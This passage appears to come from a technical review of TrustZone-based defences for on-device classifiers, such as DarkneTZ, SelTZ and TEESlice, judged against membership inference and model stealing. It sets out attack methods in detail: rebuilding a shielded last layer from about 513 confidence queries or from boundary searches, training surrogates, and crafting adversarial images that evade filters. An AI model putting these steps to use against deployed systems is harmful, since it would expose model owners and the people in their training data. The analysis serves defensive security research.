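In a linear classifier whose weight vector has norm $\lVert w \rVert = 2$, a record at a distance of 1.95 from the decision boundary has a logit of 3.9 and a confidence of 98%. Measuring the distance therefore recovers the logit behind the withheld confidence, up to the constant factor $\lVert w \rVert$. In a deep network the boundary is curved, so the relationship is only approximate.

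According to Carlini and colleagues, label-only attacks can match the balanced accuracy of attacks that use shadow models and confidence scores, but the researchers leave open whether they also work at low false-positive rates. It is therefore unclear how well an attacker could identify particular people from labels, even if the average leakage is similar.

Label-only attacks also get around defences that only alter the confidence scores. MemGuard, a 2019 defence, adds noise to the confidence vector to mislead membership attacks without changing the top class. Mo and colleagues object that an attacker who controls the operating system could watch the device add the noise. Adding the noise inside TrustZone would prevent this, but a label-only attacker would still receive the same labels.

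Finding the boundary can take thousands of queries per record. An online service can detect and limit these queries, but someone holding the phone can run them all unless the trusted application enforces a limit. At 0.1 seconds each, 2,500 queries take about four minutes.

Shielding only the last layer may make the search easier. The trusted application reads the penultimate activations from shared memory, where the attacker can write any values they like. Because the last layer is linear, its boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat, and the distance to it from a record's penultimate activations is exactly

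$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two class scores, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the weights that produce them. By changing the activations until the label switches from $i$ to $j$, an attacker could measure the gap between the two scores, apart from a factor that is the same for every record. (Similar queries can reveal the shielded weights, which matters for model stealing.) Mo and colleagues did not test this attack, and neither did Yang and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. It would not work if the whole network were shielded, because the attacker could then alter only the original record.

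### Can apps manage with labels alone?

The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that many apps can return only a label. They chose eight common tasks for on-device models and examined three of the most downloaded apps for each, from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They checked each app manually and found that all 24 returned only a label and kept the confidence scores as intermediate results.

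This is good evidence that popular apps can work without showing scores to their users, but weaker evidence about what an attacker can see, because anyone who controls the operating system can read intermediate results in the normal world. To benefit from label-only output, an app would have to compute the scores and choose the label inside the secure world.

The sample is also small and limited to popular apps. Even if the 24 apps had been chosen at random, the result would be consistent with about 12% of all apps returning scores. A medical app might need to report a probability so that a doctor can decide whether to order another test. Other apps may show a label only when the score exceeds some limit, so a missing label reveals that the score did not exceed it.

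Zhang and colleagues aim to reduce the attacker to label-only access, and they explicitly exclude leakage through the labels from that goal. Their surrogate attack, which trains a copy of the model on the device's labels, also exploits this leakage.

### Limiting the leak during training

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a training record, whatever the device exposes. The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the provider computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, and adds random noise before updating the weights. This keeps any single record from having much influence on the result.

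Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the formal definition. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. To see what this means for membership inference, let $S$ be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to call a particular record a member. If the record is in $D$ but not in $D'$, the left side is the attacker's true-positive rate and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate:

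$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The table shows the resulting limits, ignoring $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest precision if 10% of records are members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 69% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.7% |

These limits hold for any attack, including future ones. They hold even if the attacker can read every layer and the full confidence vector, because anything computed from a differentially private model has the same guarantee. A provider would not need TrustZone to protect the training data, though differential privacy does not prevent anyone from copying the weights.

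Mo and colleagues preferred isolation because it leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. Differential privacy can still reduce accuracy severely when a network trains from scratch. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD reaches 56.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. Its own method reaches 83.0%, but with a weaker guarantee that protects the training images and not their labels. The best ImageNet result that *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites is 39.2%, at an $\varepsilon$ of 8.

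Starting from a network trained on public images helps a lot if those images resemble the private ones. With this approach, Mokhtari and colleagues reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. Medical images are harder. The next table gives their results for diagnosing diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, where a higher AUC means better diagnosis.

| Public images used first | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | No privacy |
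|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

With public images, strong privacy at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 reduced performance by 14 points, while an $\varepsilon$ of 3 reduced it by only 4. However, Mokhtari and colleagues cite an AUC of 95.1% for the best classifier trained without privacy, and the loss compared with that classifier would be much larger.

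Training with less noise may be enough to stop the attacks known today. Carlini and colleagues found that very small amounts of noise reduced LiRA to chance on a simple CIFAR-10 classifier when the limit on the gradients was fairly loose. The classifier was then 74% to 77% accurate, against 84% with the loosest limit and no noise. The formal guarantee at that noise level was too weak to rule out a better attack, so a provider who used so little noise would be relying on tests against existing attacks, as with shielding.

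## Does the same split protect the weights?

Mo and colleagues write that hiding a single layer gives "reliable model privacy". Huang and colleagues list DarkneTZ among the defences against model stealing, although the tests in the DarkneTZ paper covered only membership inference. When Zhang and colleagues tried to copy networks with a shielded last layer, their copies were on average only about 6 percentage points less accurate than copies of unprotected networks.

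### Nearly all the weights stay readable

The last layer of ResNet18 turns 512 features into one score per class. With 100 classes, its weights and biases number

$$512 \times 100 + 100 = 51{,}300$$

The whole network has about 11.2 million weights, so splitting it before the last layer leaves 99.5% of them in the normal world. The table shows the same calculation for other image classifiers, using their standard layer sizes. AlexNet and the first VGG16 are the versions for small images, which have one fully connected layer.

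| Network | Classes | Last layer | Whole network | Share left readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small images | 100 | 25,700 | 2.5 million | 99.0% |
| ResNet18 | 100 | 51,300 | 11.2 million | 99.5% |
| VGG16, small images | 100 | 51,300 | 14.8 million | 99.7% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,097,000 | 138.4 million | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,049,000 | 25.6 million | 92.0% |
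| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,000 | 3.5 million | 63.5% |

MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, has more than a third of its weights in its last layer. The usual "over 99%" figure therefore holds for networks with few classes, but not for every classifier on a phone.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the exposed layers in designs like DarkneTZ as completely unprotected. An attacker can indeed read their weights, but the number of readable weights is a crude measure of the damage. A thief wants a working model, and a classifier without its last layer produces no class scores. A more useful measure is how well the attacker can replace the shielded layers.

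### How good are the copies?

Zhang and colleagues ran that test with the surrogate models from their membership experiments. The attacker again sent fewer queries than 1% of the training set's size. This time the researchers measured how many test images the surrogates classified correctly.

For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 77.15% with the last layer shielded, compared with 83.72% with nothing shielded and 24.38% with the whole model shielded. On UTKFace, the corresponding figures were 88.74%, 90.01% and 48.62%. The next table averages the results over AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, and adds the surrogates' agreement with the originals.

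| Data | Classes | Nothing shielded | Last layer shielded | Whole model shielded | Agreement, last layer shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9% | 84.2% | 19.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.3% | 58.5% | 12.3% | 67.2% |
| STL10 | 10 | 84.7% | 83.5% | 18.6% | 93.1% |
| UTKFace | 4 | 90.8% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 94.4% |
| All twelve cases | | 84.2% | 78.3% | 24.3% | 85.7% |

Shielding the whole model lowered the thief's accuracy by about 60 percentage points. Shielding only the last layer lowered it by about 6, so the thief kept 90% of the advantage. In the membership experiments on the same three networks, the attacker kept 71%.

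Zhang and colleagues report the surrogate's accuracy as a multiple of its accuracy when the whole model is shielded. On average, this ratio was 3.92 with the last layer shielded and 4.28 with nothing shielded. The ratio depends heavily on the number of classes. On UTKFace it can hardly exceed 2, because the surrogate is nearly 50% accurate even when the whole model is shielded. A surrogate could reach that accuracy just by always naming the largest of the four groups, which makes up a little under half of the photographs.

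The split protected the weights best on CIFAR-100, where the surrogates lost about 12 points. Fewer than 500 queries means fewer than five images per class, which is little data for fitting a layer with 100 outputs. The defence worked best for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 56.60% to 41.57% and agreement with the original fell from 96.69% to 52.47%.

Even this poor copy can help an attacker fool the original model. The attacker makes tiny changes to an image until the surrogate misclassifies it, then gives the altered image to the device. Images that Zhang and colleagues prepared on the AlexNet surrogate fooled the original 95% of the time. Across all twelve cases, the success rate was between 95% and 100% with the last layer shielded, and between 7% and 26% with the whole model shielded. This is probably because the surrogate and the original share their exposed layers, so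 a change that distorts the features in one distorts them in the other. Shielding the last layer therefore gives a company almost no protection against people evading its fraud detector or content filter.

Small differences in these results are weak evidence. A thief who takes an unshielded model has an exact copy, which should agree with the original on every image, but measured agreement ranged from 93.9% to 99.95%, and the paper doesn't explain the shortfall. Whatever caused it could also produce a difference of a point or two between configurations, but not the far larger gap between the last two shielding levels.

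### Why a last layer is easy to replace

Most of the data and computation needed to train a classifier from scratch goes into finding features that separate the classes. Once those features exist, the last layer only has to combine them. The attacker also knows that suitable weights exist, because the device is using them. A few hundred labelled images are often enough to find a close substitute.

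A design called eNNclave divides the network the other way round. The normal world runs layers from a public model that was never trained on the private data, and only the last part of the network, which runs inside the TEE, is trained for the task. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by 34% on average, though they don't specify whether that means percentage points or a relative loss. Their original networks averaged 83%, so accuracy would fall to roughly 50% to 55%.

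| Features | Last layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the target network | Rebuilt by a thief, using less than 1% as many images as the training set | 78% |
| From a public model | Trained by the owner on the private data | Roughly 50–55% |

The comparison is rough, because the two averages may cover slightly different sets of networks. Still, a thief with the target's features and very little data did much better than an owner with public features and all the data. Most of what the private training produced was in the layers DarkneTZ exposes.

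The evidence that Mo and colleagues cite for shielding the last layers supports the same conclusion. It also shows that a network's first layers transfer more easily to new datasets, which makes them the most useful layers to a thief.

### How much would have to be shielded?

Zhang and colleagues repeated their search for a sufficient cut, this time stopping when the surrogate was about as inaccurate as with the whole model shielded. The table shows the share of the computation inside the TEE at that point when layers are shielded from the output backward.

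| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 39.44% | 39.44% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.46% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.23% |

Protecting the weights required shielding the whole network in eight of the twelve cases. The average share shielded was 82.13%, compared with 16.51% for the membership attack. Starting from the output still required the least shielding. Working forward from the input required 94.88%, shielding the largest weights required 90.60%, and choosing layers at random required 95.42%.

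Defending against attackers who want to fool the original network with altered images required even more shielding, and in ten of the twelve cases the whole network had to be in the TEE.

The four cases with less computation to shield are more demanding than they look, because late layers hold many weights for the computation they need. Going by the layer sizes, 39.44% of AlexNet's computation corresponds to its last two convolutional layers and its fully connected layer, which contain about 60% of its weights. For ResNet18, 37.46% of the computation corresponds to about 86% of the weights. Those ResNet18 weights would take up about 36.5 MiB at 32 bits each, but the trusted application on the HiKey board had 14 MiB.

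Shielding 82.13% of the computation also saves little time over shielding all of it. If a TEE computes 30 times more slowly than a GPU, the ratio used earlier for membership inference, a prediction takes about 25 times as long as it would on the GPU alone, compared with 30 times as long when everything is shielded.

The gap between 16.51% and 82.13% arises partly because the two attackers need different things. A membership attacker looks for traces of individual records, and hiding the last few layers removed enough of those traces for this attack to fail. A thief can use anything that training on the private data improved, and training adjusts every layer. If a provider shields the last group of convolutional layers in ResNet18, the thief can substitute the same layers from a public model and retrain them. The earlier layers, which the thief has copied exactly, already suit the private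 task.

The membership attack fails when it scores 50%, which is no better than guessing, although a better attack might succeed against the same cut. The criterion for stealing is also harder to meet, because the surrogate must be nearly as bad as one built without any of the target's weights. Having to shield 100% of the network to meet it therefore doesn't mean that shielding half achieves nothing. A provider satisfied with making copies 20 points worse could shield fewer layers. But a provider who chose the cut by testing only membership inference would have no reason to think the weights were safe.

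### Reading out the last layer through queries

The attacker in these experiments received only labels and approximated the last layer. If the device returns the full confidence vector, an attacker can calculate the layer instead of approximating it.

Write $a$ for the penultimate activations, which the attacker can read in shared memory, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ for the shielded weights and bias of class $i$. The softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so the total cancels when the attacker compares two classes:

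$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot a + (b_i - b_j)$$

The attacker can compute the left side from the device's answer and knows $a$. With 512 features, the unknowns are the 512 numbers in $w_i - w_j$ and the number $b_i - b_j$. Each query gives one linear equation, so 513 independent queries determine all 513 unknowns. The same queries work for every pair of classes, because each answer contains every class's probability.

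The attacker can write all zeros to the shared memory to get the bias differences, then set one feature at a time to 1 to get the weight differences, so they don't need images. Here is the calculation for an invented last layer with two features and three classes, A, B and C.

| Activations sent | Confidence in A, B and C | $\ln(p_A/p_B)$ | $\ln(p_A/p_C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | −1 | 0 |
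| (1, 0) | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | −1 | 1 |

The first row gives the bias differences, −1 between A and B and 0 between A and C. Subtracting the first row from the second gives the differences in the first feature's weights, 2 and 1. Subtracting it from the third gives 0 and 1 for the second feature. Three queries are enough to recover a layer with two features, and 513 are enough for one with 512. At 0.1 seconds each, the 513 queries take under a minute, and a query limit low enough to prevent this would also hinder ordinary users.

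The attacker learns only the differences between the classes' weights and biases, because adding the same vector to every $w_i$, or the same constant to every $b_i$, doesn't change the confidences for any input. For the same reason, the attacker doesn't need the original values to copy the layer's behavior exactly.

A vector common to all the classes doesn't hinder a membership attacker either. It cancels out of the gradient passed back to the exposed layers, $(w^L)^\top(p-y)$, because the entries of $p-y$ add up to zero. An attacker who has recovered the layer with 513 queries therefore has the exact gradients that shielding was meant to withhold.

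In practice, rounding would limit the precision, and the attacker might need extra queries to average out the errors. Returning only the top five scores slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. Each answer then contains four differences instead of 99, so a layer with 100 classes takes at least 12,700 queries, or about 21 minutes. The calculation fails if the secure world also holds a convolutional layer, because the non-linear function between the layers means the scores are no longer a linear function of anything the attacker can see.

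### If the device returns only a label

With only the label of class $i$, the attacker learns that for every other class $j$

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot a + (b_i - b_j) \ge 0$$

With only the predicted label, the attacker gets inequalities from each query instead of equations. One label out of 100 classes carries at most 6.6 bits of information, so recovering all 50,787 weight and bias differences to a precision of 8 bits each would take at least 61,000 queries, more than a hundred times as many as with full confidences.

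An attacker who can choose the activations can turn labels back into equations. They take one set of activations that the device labels A and another that it labels B, and keep halving the distance between them until they reach the point where the label changes. At that point the two scores are equal, which gives

$$(w_A - w_B)\cdot a + (b_A - b_B) = 0$$

Twenty halvings locate the point to within a millionth of the original distance. It takes 512 such points to determine the flat boundary between A and B, and finding them takes about 10,000 queries. Repeating this for 99 pairs of classes takes about a million queries, or 28 hours at 0.1 seconds each. One more boundary point for each additional class puts the pairs on a common scale. The attacker never learns the overall scale, so the copy's confidence scores might be too high or too low, but it would assign the same labels.

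This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that the attacker can find the boundaries between classes, that the arithmetic is precise enough, and that the trusted application neither limits queries nor rejects unusual activations. The application can't easily check whether activations came from a real image, because the layers that would produce them run outside the secure world. Limiting queries would be more useful here than against a device that returns confidences, because a million queries is far beyond normal use.

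Zhang and colleagues' method took much less effort, using their few hundred ordinary images. Label-only output therefore made a low-effort copy, which would otherwise be perfect, about 6 points less accurate on average.

### The case for shielding the last layer anyway

The split does stop someone who only copies the model file out of an app and tries to use it, because the copied layers just convert images into features. Some thieves will give up there, and the protection puts little burden on the owner. Huang and colleagues caution that stealing models from phones is difficult in practice, because developers may use their own encryption and software frameworks. An attacker has to find and decode the exposed layers before rebuilding the shielded ones.

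A provider can disable a network by hiding very few of its weights. Huang and colleagues report that NNSplitter, a defence that keeps a few scattered weights in trusted hardware and leaves altered values in their place, reduced the accuracy of unauthorised use to 10% by hiding 0.002% of the weights. However, a disabled network may still be easy to repair. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes how an attacker could find NNSplitter's altered weights. When sorted by size, trained weights form a smooth curve, and the altered ones show up as clusters. The attacker can then retrain just those weights. With DarkneTZ, the attacker doesn't need to search, because it is obvious which layer is missing.

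Refitting also requires suitable records. The attacker doesn't need an expert to label them, because the device will do that. Anyone can collect photographs of animals, but scans of a rare disease or X-ray images of a particular machine part are much harder to find. Where such images are scarce, the shielded layer may be a real obstacle, especially if the network has many classes.

In some products, the valuable part is how the network maps features to classes. For example, a timber company's network might grade boards by the company's own unpublished rules. The features might be ordinary ones for grain and knots, while the last layer encodes how the company weighs them. Hiding that layer protects the rules from inspection, but anyone with enough boards can learn them from the grades the device returns. The rules would be safer if the trusted application used the grade internally and returned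 something less specific, such as whether to accept the board.

The split protects the weights best when only the last layer had any private training and the provider took all the others unchanged from a public model. Shielding the last layer then hides all the private weights. eNNclave works this way, with the loss of accuracy described above. Even then, 513 queries would reveal the layer if the device returned full confidences.

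For most classifiers, shielding the last layer is best thought of as a low-overhead deterrent. It inconveniences a casual copier, but a competitor with a few hundred relevant images and some knowledge of machine learning can get around it.

### Do the benchmark's assumptions favour the attacker?

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues rest on several assumptions, and changing them would not always help the defence.

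As in the membership experiments, finding a matching public model hardly matters when only the last layer is missing. It matters much more for the 82.13% figure, because there the public model replaces large missing parts of the network. A provider with an unusual architecture might be adequately protected by shielding less of the network than the table suggests.

The limit on queries has the opposite effect. Someone who owns the device can usually get far more than a few hundred labels, and Zhang and colleagues note that stealing a fully hidden model normally takes tens of thousands. More labels should improve the copy whether the last layer or the whole model is shielded, but they probably help more when the whole model is shielded, because the thief has more left to learn.

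In *MirageNet*, Zheng and colleagues test a better-equipped attacker, who has up to 10% of the original training data. They find that copies of unprotected models are 2.60 times as accurate as copies of fully shielded ones, compared with 4.28 times in Zhang and colleagues' study. The lower ratio is consistent with extra data helping against whole-model shielding, but the two studies used different networks and datasets. *MirageNet* is also an unfinished draft that still contains placeholder text, and it did not measure DarkneTZ. It reports that copies of models protected by its own defence were only 0.56 times as accurate as copies of fully shielded ones, which is odd, because an attacker could always ignore the exposed weights and do as well as against a fully shielded model.

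So the advantage of whole-model shielding over DarkneTZ is probably smaller than a factor of 3.92 against a determined thief, because whole-model shielding protects less well against one. The thief can still copy a network protected by DarkneTZ just as well as before. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, but only for whole-model shielding and their own replacement design, so how quickly the gap closes for DarkneTZ is unknown.

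All the networks were small image classifiers with at most 100 classes. Within that range, greater depth made the split less effective:

| Network | Average accuracy lost by the thief when the last layer is shielded |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6.6 points |
| ResNet34 | 3.3 points |
| VGG16 | 4.8 points |
| VGG19 | 2.4 points |

The loss roughly halved in both families, but each figure is an average over four datasets, and some of the individual differences are within the noise. More classes had the opposite effect, as seen with CIFAR-100. A network with 1,000 classes might therefore be harder to complete with so few labels, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. Language models raise separate questions because their output layers choose from a much larger set of possible answers.

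### Networks trained from scratch

Every network in the benchmark started from a public model, so part of what the thief copied was never secret. A company with a lot of its own data might instead train a network from scratch, and every exposed layer would then be learned from that data.

There is no obvious reason why training the network from scratch would make the last layer harder to rebuild. The features still come straight from the target, a last layer that works well with them still exists, and the calculation with 513 queries doesn't depend on how the network was trained. The owner loses more, though, because DarkneTZ exposes features that may not be available anywhere else. If the network had been adapted from a public model, a competitor could have started from the same public features.

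A competitor may want to use the exposed layers for a different task. Suppose a company trains a network on millions of its own satellite images to recognise crops. A competitor could copy the exposed layers, add a new last layer and train it to recognise flood damage. This would not require querying the device, so neither label-only output nor a limit on queries would prevent it. Accuracy and agreement on the original task, the two measures used for model stealing, would not reveal this kind of theft.

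Shielding several convolutional layers could be more effective, however, if no public model resembles the network. The attacker would then have to train those layers from random weights, and a few hundred labels are unlikely to be enough. In that case, the 82.13% average might overstate how much a provider needs to shield, though no experiment here tests this.

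## Can the design be repaired without shielding the whole network?

A better design might fix two faults in DarkneTZ. The secure world has too little memory for many late layers, and the layers left in the normal world carry information from the private training data. Researchers who tried to fit more into the secure world tested their designs only against membership inference, or against no attack. Protection against model stealing comes mainly from designs that change what is exposed to the normal world.

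### Hiding large layers in pieces

Yang and colleagues hide the last three layers of a network, even if one of those layers is too large for the secure world. They exploit the way a convolutional layer computes its outputs. Its input is a stack of feature maps $I_1, \dots, I_M$, and each output map is a sum

$$O_n = \sum_{m=1}^{M} K_{nm} * I_m$$

where $K_{nm}$ is the small filter that connects input $m$ to output $n$, and $*$ is convolution. The trusted application can compute the terms a few at a time and keep a running total. A layer with 512 input maps, 512 output maps and 3-by-3 filters has about 2.4 million weights, which take up 9 MiB at 32 bits, but each filter $K_{nm}$ has only nine. The normal world stores the filters in encrypted form and sends over as many as fit. The drawback is that every prediction needs many transfers, and the trusted application has to decrypt the weights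 again each time.

The second step is quantization, which stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number multiplied by a scale factor. Yang and colleagues try 100 scale factors for each layer. For all layers but the last, they keep the one that changes the network's output least. For the last layer, they choose the scale factor $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert O - \hat{O} \rVert_2 + \alpha A$$

Here $O$ and $\hat{O}$ are the outputs before and after quantization, $A$ is the accuracy of a membership attack that the provider runs on its own model, and $\alpha$ sets how much $A$ counts. The provider can train this attack easily because it knows who is in the training set. The aim is to choose rounding errors that make members and non-members harder to tell apart.

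Quantization lowered the networks' accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points and roughly halved the time per image. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, the protected AlexNet went from 13.06 to 6.62 seconds and the protected ResNet-20 from 5.30 to 2.27, which is faster than the unprotected original.

Yang and colleagues report reductions of 28.8%, 11% and 35.3% for gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-100, all in percentage points. Their reductions for attacks on the confidence vector are also in percentage points, but they compare two different attackers, because the attacker's shadow model has the same architecture as the target before quantization and a different one afterwards.

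| Network | Original, same architecture | Quantized, same architecture | Quantized, best other architecture | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 87.7% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 18.5 |
| VGG-16 | 87.4% | 84.5% | 74.0% | 13.4 |
| ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 88.9% | 64.8% | 29.6 |

Against an attacker who knows the architecture, quantization reduced the attack's success on AlexNet by 17.8 points, but by only 2.9 and 5.5 points on the other two networks. The larger figures therefore depend on keeping the architecture secret. Yang and colleagues encrypt the configuration file that describes it, but when the app starts, the trusted application decrypts the file into shared memory, where an attacker who controls the normal world can read it. The "same architecture" columns are the better guide to the defence's effect, but even they may overstate it, because an attacker could also quantize the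 shadow model.

Yang and colleagues did not test model stealing. In Zhang and colleagues' stealing experiments, hiding AlexNet's last layer and its last two convolutional layers was enough protection on two of four datasets. Hiding large layers in pieces might therefore protect the weights of some networks.

### Hiding part of every layer

*SelTZ* divides the weights within a layer. Convolution is linear, so if $W_s$ holds the secret weights and $W_n$ the rest, with zeros filling the gaps in each, then

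$$\text{Conv}(X, W) = \text{Conv}(X, W_s) + \text{Conv}(X, W_n)$$

The two worlds compute their parts at the same time. The secure world then adds the results and applies the ReLU, the non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Taking the largest weights was the most consistent way to choose the secret ones.

SelTZ was tested only against membership inference. The attack's accuracy was between 91.0% and 94.8% on three unprotected CIFAR-100 networks and fell towards 50% as SelTZ hid more weights. On ResNet-20, hiding a randomly chosen 10% of the weights was enough to bring it close to 50%.

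That last result is better evidence of the attack's limits than of the defence's strength. The attacker captured the activations visible in the normal world and passed them to attack models trained in advance. The paper does not describe retraining those models on the incomplete activations that SelTZ exposes. Removing a tenth of the weights changes nearly every activation, so an attack model trained on complete activations may fail even if the incomplete ones still reveal membership. An attacker who knew about the defence would train on incomplete activations.

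Another result is hard to explain if the attack was sound. Using Shapley values to choose which weights to hide, in theory SelTZ's best method, did not weaken the attack on ResNet-20, however many weights were hidden. The paper attributes this to a poor estimate of those values. But a poor ranking should work about as well as a random choice, and hiding randomly chosen weights reduced the attack to chance level.

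SelTZ is meant to keep every layer's activations in the secure world, but its layer tables place part of the last layer in the normal world. The normal world needs the penultimate activations to compute that part, so the design exposes them. In AlexNet, these are the pooled outputs of the last convolutional layer, much the same values from which Nasr and colleagues inferred membership with 74.1% accuracy.

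The attacker in this test used no gradients, no confidence vector and no surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues used a surrogate to attack a related design that hides the largest 1% of a network's weights, and their attack was right 62.3% of the time on average. SelTZ hides more weights, including some entire layers, so it might resist such an attack better.

SelTZ's advertised speed-up of 7.3 times over DarkneTZ is for VGG-7, where the time fell from 155 to 21 milliseconds. DarkneTZ was running all of VGG-7 in the secure world, using 1.34 MB, so the largest gain is on a network small enough not to need splitting. SelTZ was 1.6 times as fast on AlexNet, where DarkneTZ shielded the last four layers, and 1.43 times as fast on ResNet-20, where DarkneTZ shielded the last two. There was no comparison with shielding the last layer alone.

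SelTZ might also make the network harder to steal. Judging by the layer sizes, about 37% of AlexNet's weights would stay readable if SelTZ hid 10% of the weights in each layer it divides, compared with 99% when only the last layer is shielded. It is not known whether a thief could rebuild the network from that 37%.

### Making the secure world bigger

The 16 MB limit in OP-TEE is a setting that a manufacturer can change. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, changed it on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with 1 GB of memory. They reserve as much memory for the secure world as the network's weights, its activations and the trusted kernel need in total, so the whole network runs in TrustZone. ResNet-18 needs 144.5 MB.

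Raising the limit causes two problems. First, the enlarged secure region can overlap with shared memory, which would let the normal world read part of it. Xie and colleagues therefore give the secure region priority wherever the two overlap. Second, calls become slower, because OP-TEE rebuilds its map of the application's memory every time the normal world calls it. This took 2.0 milliseconds per call with 16 MB of secure memory and 57.1 milliseconds with 500 MB. Keeping the map for the whole session cut the time to 0.14 milliseconds. All this required changing only 32 lines of OP-TEE.

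Xie and colleagues report that ResNet-18 took 18.7 seconds per image with every layer in TrustZone and 52.8 seconds with only the last layer there. Hiding more layers can't by itself make a network faster, so the last-layer version probably ran older, slower code. They had compiled their own version with more aggressive optimisation and written a new maths library for it, and these two changes alone made inference in the secure world about three times as fast.

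Their energy measurements allow a fairer comparison. Running a network called Darknet Reference in the secure world took 7.5% more energy than running it in the normal world, at 0.6% more power. Energy is power multiplied by time, so each prediction took about

$$\frac{1.075}{1.006} - 1 \approx 7\%$$

longer. On a device that runs its networks on the main processor anyway, shielding everything may therefore add very little delay. The comparison would look much worse on a phone that normally uses a GPU or an NPU, and the device permanently loses the memory it reserves, about a seventh of the total on this board.

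Xie and colleagues ran no attacks. Because all the weights stay in the secure world, a thief can only use queries, as with any whole-model shielding. But the app apparently receives the most likely classes with their probabilities, which makes both stealing and membership inference easier than if it received only a label.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a newer alternative to TrustZone, runs protected virtual machines, called realms, whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read. Xie and colleagues note in a comparison of TEEs that CCA protects memory page by page, whereas TrustZone protects whole regions. A device could therefore assemble memory for a network from scattered free pages and reclaim it afterwards, instead of reserving it permanently as TrustZone requires.

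However, more memory would not make the main processor faster. Zhang and colleagues expect newer TEEs, including CCA, to remain much slower than GPUs. Mao and colleagues also point out that most TEEs with large secure memories are built for cloud servers, not phones or laptops.

### Training the private part separately

If the secure world has to stay small, a designer might try shielding a different part of the network. Zhang and colleagues tested several choices with the same surrogate attacks they used against DarkneTZ. The table gives the attacker's average accuracy as a multiple of its accuracy against whole-model shielding, so 1.00 is normally the best result a design can achieve.

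| What the TEE holds | Model stealing | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| First four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Largest 1% of the weights | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| A random 20% of the layers | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| ReLU layers, with the exposed weights disguised | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Private slices (TEESlice) | 1.23 | 1.00 |

Every design except the last one starts with a network already trained on private data and then decides which part to hide. Training adjusts all the layers, so whatever stays outside the TEE contains some of what the network learned. Zhang and colleagues propose TEESlice, in which the provider first decides which part will be public and then trains only the rest on the private data.

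The public part, or backbone, is a network that anyone can download. In the experiments, it was a ResNet18. The private part consists of small extra layers called slices, which the provider adds and trims as follows:

1. Connect pairs of nearby backbone layers with slices, each 18 times smaller than the backbone layer whose output it supplements.
2. Multiply each slice's output by an importance score, and train the slices and scores together on the private data. The training penalises size as well as errors.
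3. Remove the slices with the lowest scores and train the rest again. Continue for as long as the accuracy stays within 1% of that of an ordinary network.

eNNclave also keeps a public backbone, but it trains only the end of the network and loses a lot of accuracy. TEESlice can correct the public features at many points along the way. Its networks were about as accurate as the originals, with an average relative loss of 0.34% on ResNet18 and VGG16. Individual results varied more. The ResNet18 for CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, and three of the four ResNet18 networks lost more than the 1% that the procedure is supposed to allow.

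### Masking the data that crosses

At prediction time, the TEE runs the slices and the non-linear functions, and the GPU runs the backbone's convolutions. The GPU belongs to the normal world, and the activations it receives now depend on the private slices. If an attacker could read them, they could work out the slices' weights from the inputs and outputs. TEESlice therefore adds a random mask $r$ to the activations $h$ before they leave the TEE:

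$$h_e = (h + r) \bmod p$$

The GPU applies its linear operation $g$ to the masked values and returns $g(h_e)$. Because $g$ is linear, the TEE can subtract the mask's contribution:

$$g(h) = \big(g(h_e) - g(r)\big) \bmod p$$

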